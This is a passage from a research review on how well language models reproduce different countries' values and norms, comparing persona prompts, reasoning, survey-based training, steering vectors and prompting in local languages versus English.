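In a test unrelated to culture, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models endorse with the values their responses express. The distance between the two was slightly larger when the models reasoned first (0.1785) than when they answered directly (0.1685). If something similar happens when a model plays a persona, the model could write a good paragraph about an Egyptian's values and then choose an answer that doesn't follow from them.

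Wang and colleagues tested the effect of training a model to reason, rather than prompting it to write a paragraph of reasoning. They compared two models trained to reason at length with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. Both kinds answered as people from 18 countries, and the score measured how close their answers came to the most common ones.

| Model | Without norms | With norms supplied |
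|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 62.96 | 64.10 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 64.13 | 65.60 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary | 66.56 | 68.86 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 65.55 | 68.24 |

The reasoning version was better for Llama and worse for Qwen, with or without the norms. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make better use of norms, since their scores rose more, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points. In Kabir and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five models trained to reason at length, had the best average soft score in English, 76.0, with GPT-4o next at 68.5. DeepSeek-R1 is very different from the other models in other ways too, so its lead may have other causes.

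Wang and colleagues give an example of how reasoning can go wrong. They asked a model with an American background whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. The model reasoned about its personal feelings, then about empathy and compassion, and concluded that it would not object, although most Americans do. Its reasoning had led it back to its default values. After training on reasoning that drew on American norms, the model considered community health and safety instead and gave the majority's answer. The example was hand-picked, but it suggests why the content of the reasoning matters more than its presence.

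### Supplying what the model doesn't know

The seven points contain no information about Egyptians, and information seems to be what helps, at least in a form the model can use. Wang and colleagues' most effective norms, based on survey answers to other questions on the same topic, raised the Qwen reasoning model's score by 2.69 points.

The norms were less useful when the model wrote them from more detailed information. They added only 0.39 points when it was given all the options ranked by popularity. Five unprocessed questions and answers raised the Qwen model's score by 1.66 points but lowered the scores of two smaller models by 0.84 and 2.08. The best version of training, which taught the Qwen model to reason with norms, raised its score by 1.35 points, half as much as putting the norms in the prompt. However, the task was easy because answers to questions on the same topic are often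 linked. For example, someone who knows that most Americans believe in heaven can guess what they think about life after death.

The results are less encouraging when the information and the test have different forms. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 900 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should give everyone the same bonus. The dilemmas cover the nine cultural dimensions of GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the error was the average distance between these ratings and the country's scores.

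Mentioning that the user came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Another condition added the country's nine GLOBE scores to the prompt. Although the researchers used these same scores for marking, the results were inconsistent and often no better than the plain model's. A score for power distance is evidently hard to turn into advice about a bonus, at least for a model of this size. Norms written in ordinary sentences may be easier to apply, but nobody in these studies tried both on the same test.

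### Training on surveys and on conversations

PLURAL is a training dataset. Agarwal and colleagues started with real people's answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, keeping only questions about what people ought to do. They used language models to turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. The published dataset has about 500,000 examples based on 2,000 people in 20 countries. Training then makes a model more likely to give the fitting reply than the other one.

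With a separate version of Llama for each country, the error fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. The survey answers seem to contribute to this reduction. In a separate comparison for India, PLURAL reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the same number of examples based on invented personas.

Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two answers was more typical of their country's values, without knowing which model had written each. They preferred the trained model's answers to the plain model's with a probability of 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. The probability in Brazil was 0.58, which could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the dilemmas on which the two models' ratings differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

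After training on half a million examples, the five models still resembled one another far more than the countries do. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, or 30% with a different training method. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from a shared shift away from Llama's default. Eriksson and colleagues found the same compression of differences between countries in prompted models.

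Liu and colleagues tried to teach models values through behaviour instead of survey answers. Two copies of a large Llama model played people in everyday scenes, such as a conversation in a teahouse in Suzhou, and smaller models learned from the conversations and from notes on what each speaker intended. With ordinary personas, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 39.7%, and it gained 11.9 points when the survey questions were in the local languages. But Mistral gained only 1 point in English and Qwen2.5 7B lost 0.8, so the gains depended heavily on the model.

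Wang and colleagues' control experiments are also relevant to prompting. Training Llama on conversations about facts from Wikipedia's pages on the five cultures gave an accuracy of 32.4%, while training it on conversations about school mathematics gave 32.6% or 32.9%, depending on the data. General facts about a culture therefore helped the model predict its people's values no more than mathematics did. If the same is true of facts in a prompt, a model that recalls Chinese history in its paragraph of reasoning is unlikely to answer more like Chinese respondents. Information about opinions on closely related subjects did help the models.

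This evidence gives little reason to choose the anthropological prompt over a plain persona. In the only test that kept the personas the same, it produced worse individual matches in all three models, and the mixed results on other tasks don't outweigh that. The prompt might work better with the newest and largest models, but no one has tested it fairly on them.

### Predicting a person instead of playing one

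The anthropological prompt combines two roles that somewhat conflict. It asks the model to reason like an ethnographer, an outsider who reports what others think, and also to imagine that it is the person. Wedgwood and colleagues found that prediction beat role-play on average for three of their four models and tied for the fourth, so the role-play may make the anthropological prompt less effective. But their prompts named only a country and didn't ask for anthropological reasoning.

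One possible explanation is that a model can predict a view without endorsing it. In Agarwal and colleagues' results, training hardly changed the answers on gender equality. They suggest that safety training interferes, because matching some countries more closely would mean supporting unequal rights to work. A model may more readily predict that most people in a country hold such a view than express it.

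Evasive answers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When Kabir and colleagues let models answer open questions as a German or an American, about 5% to 7% of the answers fitted none of the survey's options. These evasions were mostly about God and abortion, and one model replied that a person's relationship with God is a private matter. Kabir and colleagues interpret them as an accurate reflection of secular, individualistic societies, and the models never evaded a question when they played a Bangladeshi. But Germans and Americans who took the survey did give a number for the importance of God in their lives. Forecasting doesn't reliably prevent evasion either, as Gemini's refusals in Wedgwood and colleagues' test showed.

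Prediction also makes a simulated population too uniform. If a model gives the most likely answer for every married man from Fayoum, the simulated men will all agree, although real ones don't. Role-play with invented experiences can restore some of that variety, as it may have done for Liu and colleagues' Llama model, but the answers then match fewer individuals. For advice that has to take account of what most people in a place think, variety matters less and prediction looks like the better choice.

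A prompt could easily combine the two approaches by keeping the seven points and the persona but ending with a question about how this man would answer. The model would then reason as an ethnographer throughout. Comparing this version with the original, using the same personas and questions, would show whether the weak results come from the anthropological framework or from the instruction to answer as the persona.

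## Why changing the language changes the answers

A model may answer a question differently in Turkish and in English for at least three reasons. Asking in Turkish suggests that the person asking is Turkish. The model may have learned things from Turkish text that it can't easily use in English. And the Turkish question may not mean quite the same as the English one. However, the model's later training, much of it in English, may pull its answers towards one default in every language, which would limit how much asking in Turkish changes them.

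All four explanations can be true at once, but they affect the choice of prompt differently. If Turkish is only a hint, the word "Turkish" in an English prompt can replace it, but if some knowledge is available only in Turkish, the prompt has to be in Turkish to draw on it.

### Language as a hint about the speaker

A model that learns to predict Turkish text may pick up the opinions of the people who write it, as the first experiments assumed. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that this is the root cause of why answers differ between languages. If so, the language of a prompt should work like any other clue about the speaker. It should matter most when the prompt has no other clues, and hardly at all when it names the country. It should also be a weaker clue if people in many countries write the language, as with Arabic or Spanish.

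*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting in a culture's language with naming the country. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model had learned the colour of Japanese pumpkins, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to bring up that answer.

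The main test used questions with two possible answers, one American and one from another country. For example, a model might be asked whether George or Sergey is a more common name "here". The researchers asked in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming a country, and compared the results with English prompts that began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia". The English prompts that named a country usually did better, by more than 10 percentage points. The gap shrank from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for the 70B version. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, even though its developers built it for many languages.

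Veselovsky and colleagues found that putting a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, currency or city, closed most of the gap, even without the country's name. The gap shrank greatly in every model and language. This is what one would expect if the language is one hint among many, and not a very strong one.

The researchers also tested where in Gemma 2 9B the hint takes effect. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer updates an internal state, a list of numbers, for every word. They ran the model on a Russian question and copied its internal state at the last word into a run on the same question in English, one layer at a time. One version labelled its options with letters and the other with numbers, so if the copied state contained a finished answer, the model would use the wrong kind of label.

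Between about layers 23 and 30, the model kept the right kind of label but became more likely to choose the Russian name. The copied state had therefore transferred the culture but not the answer. When the researchers instead copied the state from a prompt that named the country, the effect was stronger and appeared in the same layers. So language and country name seem to act through the same mechanism.

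This let the researchers change the culture without changing the prompt. They subtracted the average internal state for prompts without a country from the average for prompts with one. They then added the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it answered. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model chose the local answer. Guessing would give 50%.

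| Country | Language only | Vector from other cultures | Vector from this culture | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

Even a vector averaged over other cultures helped, so it may partly act as a general instruction to fit the answer to the language of the prompt. The researchers saw a similar improvement when every option came from a different culture, which suggests that the vector doesn't just mean "not American". Vectors they computed from English prompts also worked in the other languages.

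These questions are mostly about names, cities and customs, and changing the language may affect answers about values differently. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) tested whether training on text in a language changes the values a model expresses. They took mT5, a multilingual model, and trained it further on a few thousand sentences in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. The sentences came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran and had the same content in all four languages. Before and after this training, they gave the model 237 World Values Survey questions in 13 languages, written as sentences with a gap to fill, as Arora and colleagues had done.

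Training on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia changed between 7% and 35% of the answers, about as many as training on English news articles did. Training on the religious texts changed between 9% and 43%. But the language of the training text made little difference to which answers changed. On average, 14% of the changes occurred with only one of the four training languages.

The answers also did not reliably move towards the people who speak the language of the question. Choenni and colleagues compared them with survey data from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. After training on the Bible, the correlation with the speakers' own country rose by 0.11 for German, but fell by 0.11 for Urdu, 0.08 for Serbian and 0.14 for Vietnamese. The German answers moved closer to Serbia than to Germany, and the Vietnamese answers moved closer to Germany. After training on the Quran, the correlation again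 rose for German and fell for the other three languages.

Choenni and colleagues then estimated which training sentences contributed most to each change. When training in two languages caused the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. After training in Russian, up to 62% of the influential sentences were the same whatever language the questions were in. They conclude that the meaning of the text may not have been the main cause of the changes.

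This experiment doesn't refute the idea that text carries its writers' views, because a Korean translation of the Bible contains no Korean opinions on work or trust for a model to learn. Most of the analysis also used the smallest version of mT5, with 0.3 billion parameters. The results do show that a model's answers to survey questions can change a good deal for reasons unrelated to culture, so a difference between its answers in two languages is not, by itself, evidence that it learned different values from each.

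### Knowledge that is easier to use in one language

A model might learn from Greek text how Greeks feel about people who sing on a bus, but not use that knowledge when asked in English. Some of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, respond mainly to one language. If training on Greek text stores this knowledge in the neurons that respond to Greek, an English question may leave much of it unused.

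*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some languages, models did better when the language of a question matched the culture it was about. More of the neurons specialised for the language were also active in those cases than when the two didn't match. This was true of Chinese, Indonesian, Persian and Korean for Llama 3 8B, and of Chinese and Korean for Qwen2.5 7B. Neither model had the advantage in Sundanese, nor did Qwen in Persian, and in those cases fewer of the specialised neurons were active. Spanish didn't fit the pattern, which the paper attributes to its similarity to English. These findings are correlational, so the extra activity may not have caused the better answers.

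A model's knowledge of a culture is also partly separate from its knowledge of that culture's language. According to *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), on average 56.7% of the neurons specific to a culture are not specific to its language. An English question about Greece could in principle activate these neurons. The other 43% are specific to both, so the language of the prompt may still matter.

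A rival finding is that models process many languages in a form close to English, so a Greek question and an English question about Greece would get similar answers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens, a method that converts the internal state at a middle layer into a word, as the model normally does only after the last layer. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the middle layers produced the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French ones. This didn't happen for small grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

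Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and counted the words whose English equivalents appeared in this way. In Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, the share was 71% for Gemma 2 27B, 69% for Mixtral 8x22B, 55% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41% for Aya 23 35B, which had learned from the widest range of languages. The detour through English is therefore common, but its extent varies a lot between models.

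An internal state could produce an English word without being "in English", because English words dominate what these models have learned. The researchers therefore also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using vectors computed from sentences in different languages. A vector from English sentences worked better than one from German sentences at making a model write about animals in German. If the internal form were neutral between languages, the two vectors should have worked about equally well. The vectors for one topic were similar across languages but not identical, so something specific to each language remained.

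Facts also seem to be shared across languages. When the researchers blended the internal states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch, the models generally still gave the right city. But capitals appear in text in every language, so this is weak evidence about facts that only Greeks write about. A model can turn Greek words into an English-like form and still retrieve some knowledge more easily from a Greek prompt.

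If a model's processing is close to English, English associations may also influence its answers. Its answer to a Turkish question about free speech would then draw partly on what English texts say about the subject. That could explain why Anthropic's model defended freedom of expression in Turkish, although most Turks who took the survey supported the restriction.

### One default in every language

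Developers first train a chat model to predict text, which produces the base model. They then train it on example conversations, and often on people's or other models' judgements about which of two answers is better. If these examples and judgements are mostly in English and reflect similar values, they could pull the model towards one set of answers whatever the language. This would mainly explain why changing the language often has so little effect. If it is right, the base model's answers should vary more than the finished model's.

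Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with Tulu 3, a series of models that its developers made from it and released after each stage. The models played WVS respondents from twelve countries. Each persona included the person's age, sex and religion, and a summary of their values. Ziaei measured how often the answer matched the respondent's and how much the answers varied:

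spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei calculated this for each question in each country and averaged the results. The average therefore measures variety among people in the same country, not the differences between countries that compression refers to.

| Stage | Exact matches | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
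| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| Final model | 50.6% | 0.60 |

Training on example answers halved the spread and hardly improved the matches, and the later stages didn't restore it. The spread shrank more for countries outside the rich, Western group. When Ziaei trained Tulu 3 further on WVS answers, matches rose to 57.9%, but the overall ratio fell to 0.50. The ratio was 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western countries, so the model gave nearly the same answers for all Nigerians.

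The base model's answers varied too much, and part of that variation may be noise. Base models don't always respond to the content of a survey question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base picked the first option listed for 95% to 100% of questions. Ziaei's base model can't have done this consistently, or its answers would not have varied. Still, comparing answers before and after later training may partly measure whether the model has learned to take surveys.

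Ziaei did not vary the language of the prompts or the training. The closest evidence on language comes from Choenni and colleagues, who found that training in one language can make the values a model expresses in other languages more alike. When they trained mT5 on text in a single language, its answers in all 13 test languages shifted in much the same direction. When they mixed sentences from four languages, the answers stayed more distinct across the test languages, and the differences more closely matched the real differences between countries. However, they did not use English for this comparison, and the religious texts they trained on are very different from the example conversations that developers use.

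Later training is unlikely to be the only cause of the weak match with local values. The models that Arora and colleagues tested had no such training, and their answers still didn't follow the survey. The effects of later training also differ between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) measured how far base models and their instruction-tuned versions put a culture's norms ahead of personal preferences. Tuning moved Llama towards personal preferences and Qwen slightly in the same direction, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms.

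The finished models do share a default that is visible inside them. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 everyday scenarios based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host what to do with it. In Indonesia, the host should put it aside and open it later. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, always in English, and two other models judged whether the advice fitted the custom.

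When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted customs in the five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than customs elsewhere. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points and raised the share of fitting advice across all scenarios from 44% to 58% for Llama, from 40% to 63% for Gemma and from 52% to 75% for Qwen.

Arif and colleagues also measured how far adding the country's name moved the models' internal state. It moved least for the United States in all three models, as if an American setting were the default. The further it moved for a country, the more naming that country improved the advice, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Without the English-speaking countries, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.59.

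A further experiment shows that a model can have the right knowledge but give more weight to a false claim in the prompt. The researchers named the country but added a false claim about its customs, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Fitting advice fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, lower than when the prompt named no country. Then, on a sample of scenarios that Llama and Gemma had got right from the country's name, the researchers blocked each model's access to the false claim while it answered. Fitting advice rose from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma.

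How easily a country's name overcomes the default depends on the model. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested this on values with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Because direct questions often produced refusals or answers in the middle of the scale, they turned ten WVS questions into 600 dilemmas in English about family, work and law. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then measured the probability each model gave to each option. In a survey of 65 Vietnamese people, choices in the dilemmas agreed with answers to the original questions for six of the ten values.

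Researchers told language models to answer as a person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, sometimes with a detailed profile based on the country's typical World Values Survey answers. For Llama, neither prompt brought the answers significantly closer to the country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Adding a steering vector to the detailed prompt significantly improved the match for every combination of model and country except Gemma and Denmark. The vector came from pairs of opposite choices and contained no information about any country. So the models have internal directions for these values, but a prompt alone may not move them far enough along those directions.

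When the researchers steered a model along one axis of the map, it also moved along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 times as much, depending on the model. Adding the detailed prompt reduced this to between 0.53 and 0.74. The two axes are also related among real countries, with a correlation of 0.47. So a hint that makes a model's answers more traditional will probably also make them stress security more, which suits countries that follow the usual pattern but misrepresents the others.

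### When the translation asks something else

Survey translators have to choose words that respondents will understand and accept, and the result may not mean exactly the same as the original. For example, the Arabic version of the WVS question about casual sex asks about sex outside a formal marriage. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn translate the German version back into English as "sexual intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships". Both versions are more specific than the English. Someone who accepts a single casual encounter might still reject the frequent changes of partner in the German version. The Arabic wording also covers an unmarried couple who have lived together for years, which few English speakers would call casual sex.

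A model with the same values in every language could therefore give three different answers. If its answers were less approving in Arabic, this would look like a move towards Egyptian values, although only the question had changed. In Arif and colleagues' experiment with false claims, all three models followed the wording of the prompt even when it conflicted with what they had learned about the country, which suggests that such differences can have large effects.

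Whether this distorts a comparison with people depends on the source of the translation. If the Arabic prompt uses the official wording, only the English prompt differs slightly from the question people answered. If the researchers translated the question themselves, the prompts in both languages may differ from it. In either case, a difference between a model's English and Arabic answers is hard to interpret, because both the language and the meaning have changed. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn kept the official wording where they noticed such problems, so their results include these effects.

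If translation is responsible, the effects should be concentrated in a few questions and should appear whichever country the prompt names. There are signs of both. When Asseri and Asseri switched to Arabic, JEV's Saudi–American difference fell, and one sentence about breaking an organisation's rules more than accounted for the fall. When Eriksson and colleagues asked about four countries in Turkish, Claude's estimates spread out for Brazil and China as well.

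A direct test would be to translate the Arabic question back into English as literally as possible and give the model that version too. If the model's answer matched the one it gave in Arabic, the wording would explain the difference. If the answer stayed close to the one it gave to the original English question, something about Arabic itself would have to be responsible.

### When English works just as well

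Naming the country in an English prompt often works at least as well as writing the prompt in the country's language. This helps to choose between the explanations, which predict different results when a prompt already names the country.

| Explanation | Effect of also switching to the local language |
|---|---|
| The language is a hint about the speaker | Almost none |
| Some knowledge is easier to use in its own language | A better match |
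| Later training sets one default | Almost none |
| The translation changes the question | Different answers, for better or worse |

For values, the idea that language acts as a hint about the speaker holds up well. A country's name is a clearer hint, and once the prompt contains it, the language adds no new information about the speaker. But this doesn't explain why, in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's experiment, using the local language as well as the nationality made the match on indulgence much worse. A redundant hint should have left the match about the same. Differences in translation or a weaker command of some of the languages could cause such a drop.

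The shared default also still holds as an explanation, and it accounts for why changing the language alone does so little. The models contain more knowledge about other countries than their default answers suggest, and naming a country brings out more of it than changing the language does. The source of the default is less certain. Ziaei's results suggest that later training reduces the variety in how models portray people from the same country, but they don't show that English training specifically causes the default.

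Models can draw on cultural knowledge without being prompted in the culture's own language, at least for values that people discuss widely in English. The local language may still help with everyday norms, where Eriksson and colleagues found a modest benefit from using it even though every prompt named the society. After Arif and colleagues trained their models on customs in 67 countries, the models' advice still fitted the culture less than 79% of the time when the prompt gave only the country's name. Some of the knowledge missing in English may be available in other languages. Testing the same models on the same scenarios in Indonesian or Greek, with the country still named, would show whether they avoid the mistakes they make in English.

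## Why the effect is uneven across languages

Prompting in Arabic made GPT-3.5's responses more like Egyptians', while prompting in Bengali made responses less like Bangladeshis' in the models Kabir and colleagues tested. Researchers often attribute such differences to some languages being low-resource, meaning that models learn from much less text in them than in English. The term covers at least five different problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

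| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Little text | Hausa has 54 million native speakers but about 0.0001% of websites | More text in the language |
| Text by outsiders, or text translated from English | A Swahili web page that a program translated from English | Text that local people wrote for each other |
| One language, several societies | Algeria and Saudi Arabia both use Arabic | Naming the country |
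| A written standard that differs from daily speech | Egyptians read Modern Standard Arabic but speak Egyptian Arabic | Prompts and training text in the spoken variety |
| Weak command of the language | A model replies in English, or changes its answer from one attempt to the next | A better model, or an English prompt |

A language can have some of these problems without the others. Spanish has plenty of text, for example, but many countries share it.

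### How much the amount of text explains

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested the role of text quantity most directly. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 94 World Values Survey questions in 21 languages, each paired with one country. The prompt named the country and used the survey's own wording, which native speakers had transcribed and checked. The researchers estimated how much text exists in each language from its share of websites. English has 49.7%, Russian 4.1%, Serbian 0.2% and Hindi 0.04%, although Hindi has about 350 million native speakers and Serbian only 12 million. Eight of the 21 languages fall below 0.1%, the paper's cutoff for low-resource languages.

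An answer counted as an error if it differed from the population's average by at least half of that average. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates (a correlation of about −0.66) and 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's (about −0.85).

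The links are strong, but part of them may come from the way of counting errors. On a scale from 1 to 10, if a population's average is 2, an answer of 3 already counts as an error. If the average is 8, the answer has to be 4 or lower. The WVS asks whether things such as abortion and divorce are justifiable, with 1 for "never", so strict populations have low averages and a model can easily miss them by this measure. Ethical values were one of the three topics on which languages with little text had clearly higher error rates. (The other two were security and political culture.)

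Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin Chinese. Its error rate was unusually high, and the Chinese survey lacked 18 of the questions. There is far more text in Mandarin than in Hindi or Swahili, so including it would probably have weakened the link.

More seriously, the experiment can't separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of a country, because it has no English prompts about the same countries. GPT-4o may do badly on Ethiopia in Amharic because its Amharic is poor, or because it knows little about Ethiopians in any language. Swahili and Hindi did better than their share of websites would predict, and Kazemi and colleagues suspect this is because English is so common in Kenya and India. But English is also an official language in Nigeria and Zimbabwe, which were among the countries with the largest errors.

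The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for national income or for cultural similarity to rich countries. Such controls can matter a lot. In Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms, four models made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77 across 85 societies. However, the norms of these societies also tend to be closer to the average of all societies, and their people distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A model that gives every society the same average ratings will make smaller errors for a typical society, even if it has no information about that society. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these two properties, most of the link with development disappeared, and in some cases all of it did. The models' estimates are still worse for less developed societies, but this may be because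 the models have little information about any particular society, which increases errors most where norms are unusual.

The amount of text on the web in a language also doesn't determine how well a model does in it. From GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, the gap in error rates between languages with little text and languages with a lot shrank by about 10 percentage points. The web can't have changed much in that time, and Kazemi and colleagues attribute the improvement to new training data and methods. But the gap shrank partly because error rates rose in some languages with plenty of text, most of all in English.

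Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, found no consistent advantage for languages with more text. They chose 36 languages, each of which they could tie to one country, and wrote 50 dilemmas for each of five of Hofstede's dimensions. In one dilemma, the user asks whether to take a medicine that would protect the family but make the user ill. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, had to choose a side. The researchers then correlated the models' choices with the countries' scores, for example the share of individualist choices with the scores for individualism. In 20 of the 25 combinations of model and dimension, English prompts that told the model to imagine it was from the country gave a higher correlation than translated prompts that named no country.

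Kharchenko and colleagues divided the languages into three groups by their presence on the internet to test the effect of text quantity. On uncertainty avoidance, for example, GPT-4's choices correlated with the countries' scores at −0.656 in the group with the most text, 0.314 in the middle group and −0.527 in the group with the least. A correlation of −0.527 means the model still ranked the countries roughly backwards, though they present it as an improvement on −0.656. The one strong positive result they single out, 0.71 for GPT-4o on individualism, comes from the languages with the most text. The groups average twelve languages each, so a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant, and differences between groups can easily arise by chance.

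The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Kazemi and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from each population's. Kharchenko and colleagues measured whether a model ranked the countries within a group correctly, and a model can get the ranking wrong even if all its answers are fairly close. Together, the studies make it likely that errors are larger for languages with very little text, but not that adding text would be enough to remove them.

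### Models built for one language

If the main problem is that general-purpose models have seen too little text in a language, a model built for that language should do better. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three such models: Jais for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi and YandexGPT for Russian. The table compares their directional alignment under third-person forecasting with that of the four large models. The Arabic figures are averages over Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

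| Model | Arabic | Hindi (India) | Russian (Russia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model built for the language | −0.022 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.023 |

Jais's predictions were further from Arab respondents' answers than its plain English answers were, while all four large models improved. Airavata did about as well as Claude, and YandexGPT did worse than all four large models. YandexGPT did better when it answered as a Russian instead of predicting a Russian's answers, scoring 0.020, compared with 0.018 for Claude, 0.012 for GPT-5.4 and 0.006 for Qwen.

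The specialised models are also much smaller, so these results don't show that training on local text is useless. The versions of Jais and YandexGPT tested have 8 billion parameters, compared with Qwen's 235 billion, and predicting what other people think may take general ability that small models lack. The measure may also disadvantage specialised models, because it tracks improvement over each model's own English answers. If Jais's English answers were already closer to those of Egyptians than GPT-5.4's were, Jais had less room to improve. A fair test would use models of the same size and compare how far their final answers are from the survey answers.

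All four large models' scores improved more for India than for Russia, although Russian has about a hundred times Hindi's share of websites. This may be partly because Indians' answers differ more from the models' default, which leaves more to correct. Even so, a strong model can evidently make useful predictions in a language with a small share of the web, at least about a country that English texts discuss widely.

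### Who wrote the text

Kharchenko and colleagues suspect that models portray other cultures from an English-language perspective, relying on what outsiders have written. Some of the answers they collected fit this suspicion. When Llama 3 played an Armenian, it supported its advice with an Armenian proverb that doesn't exist. As a Ukrainian, it quoted a saying in Russian that is not common in Ukraine, and one of its Belarusian personas had grown up "under Soviet collective farms". Cohere's Command R+, prompted in English, gave a French persona the accent of an English caricature: "ah, zis ees a very difficult dilemma." French text is plentiful, so a shortage of it doesn't explain this last example.

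Counting the websites in a language doesn't show how much of their text was translated. A Swahili page translated from English can teach a model Swahili grammar, but it contains an English speaker's view of the world. Prompts can have the same fault. An American student and GPT-3.5 invented the dilemmas that Kharchenko and colleagues used, and a translation program put them into all 36 languages.

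Text by local people may not reflect what most of them think either. Kazemi and colleagues found the largest errors for Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. Freedom House rates Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan as "not free" and Nigeria as "partly free", and three of the four do badly in rankings of internet freedom. People there may tell an interviewer things they would not write online, though some may be cautious with interviewers too. In any country, the people who write most online differ from the rest in age, class and gender. In some places, people share their opinions mainly by voice message, text message or radio, none of which appears on websites.

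*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) suggests that prompting in English can work better even where text in the local language is plentiful. The study gave six models a survey that 598 people had taken, half of them Latin Americans and half European Americans. Participants rated how strongly they would express emotions such as pride, guilt and friendly feelings in four everyday situations. The models played people from Mexico, Chile and the United States. When playing Mexicans and Chileans, they answered in Spanish, like the Latin American participants, and then again in English.

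Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave a model one point for each pattern in the human data that it reproduced and subtracted one for each it reversed. All six models scored higher when the Latin American personas used English.

| Model | Latin Americans in Spanish | Latin Americans in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi 4 | 2 | 5 |
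| Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 5 |

They conclude that the models' knowledge of Latin Americans is better represented in English than in Spanish. They suggest this may be because English dominates the training text, the English text contains a good deal about Latin Americans, and many Latin Americans are bilingual.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models tend to choose lower numbers in Spanish. In the first round, the two groups answered in different languages, so this habit would make the simulated Mexicans seem more reserved than the simulated Americans. Using English for everyone removes that difference. Consistent with this, the scores changed only on patterns that compare Latin Americans with European Americans, such as which group is more expressive overall, and not on patterns within the Latin American group, such as whether it expresses positive emotions more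 strongly than negative ones. English is therefore safer for comparing societies, but this doesn't show that it is better for describing Mexicans on their own.

### When several societies share a language

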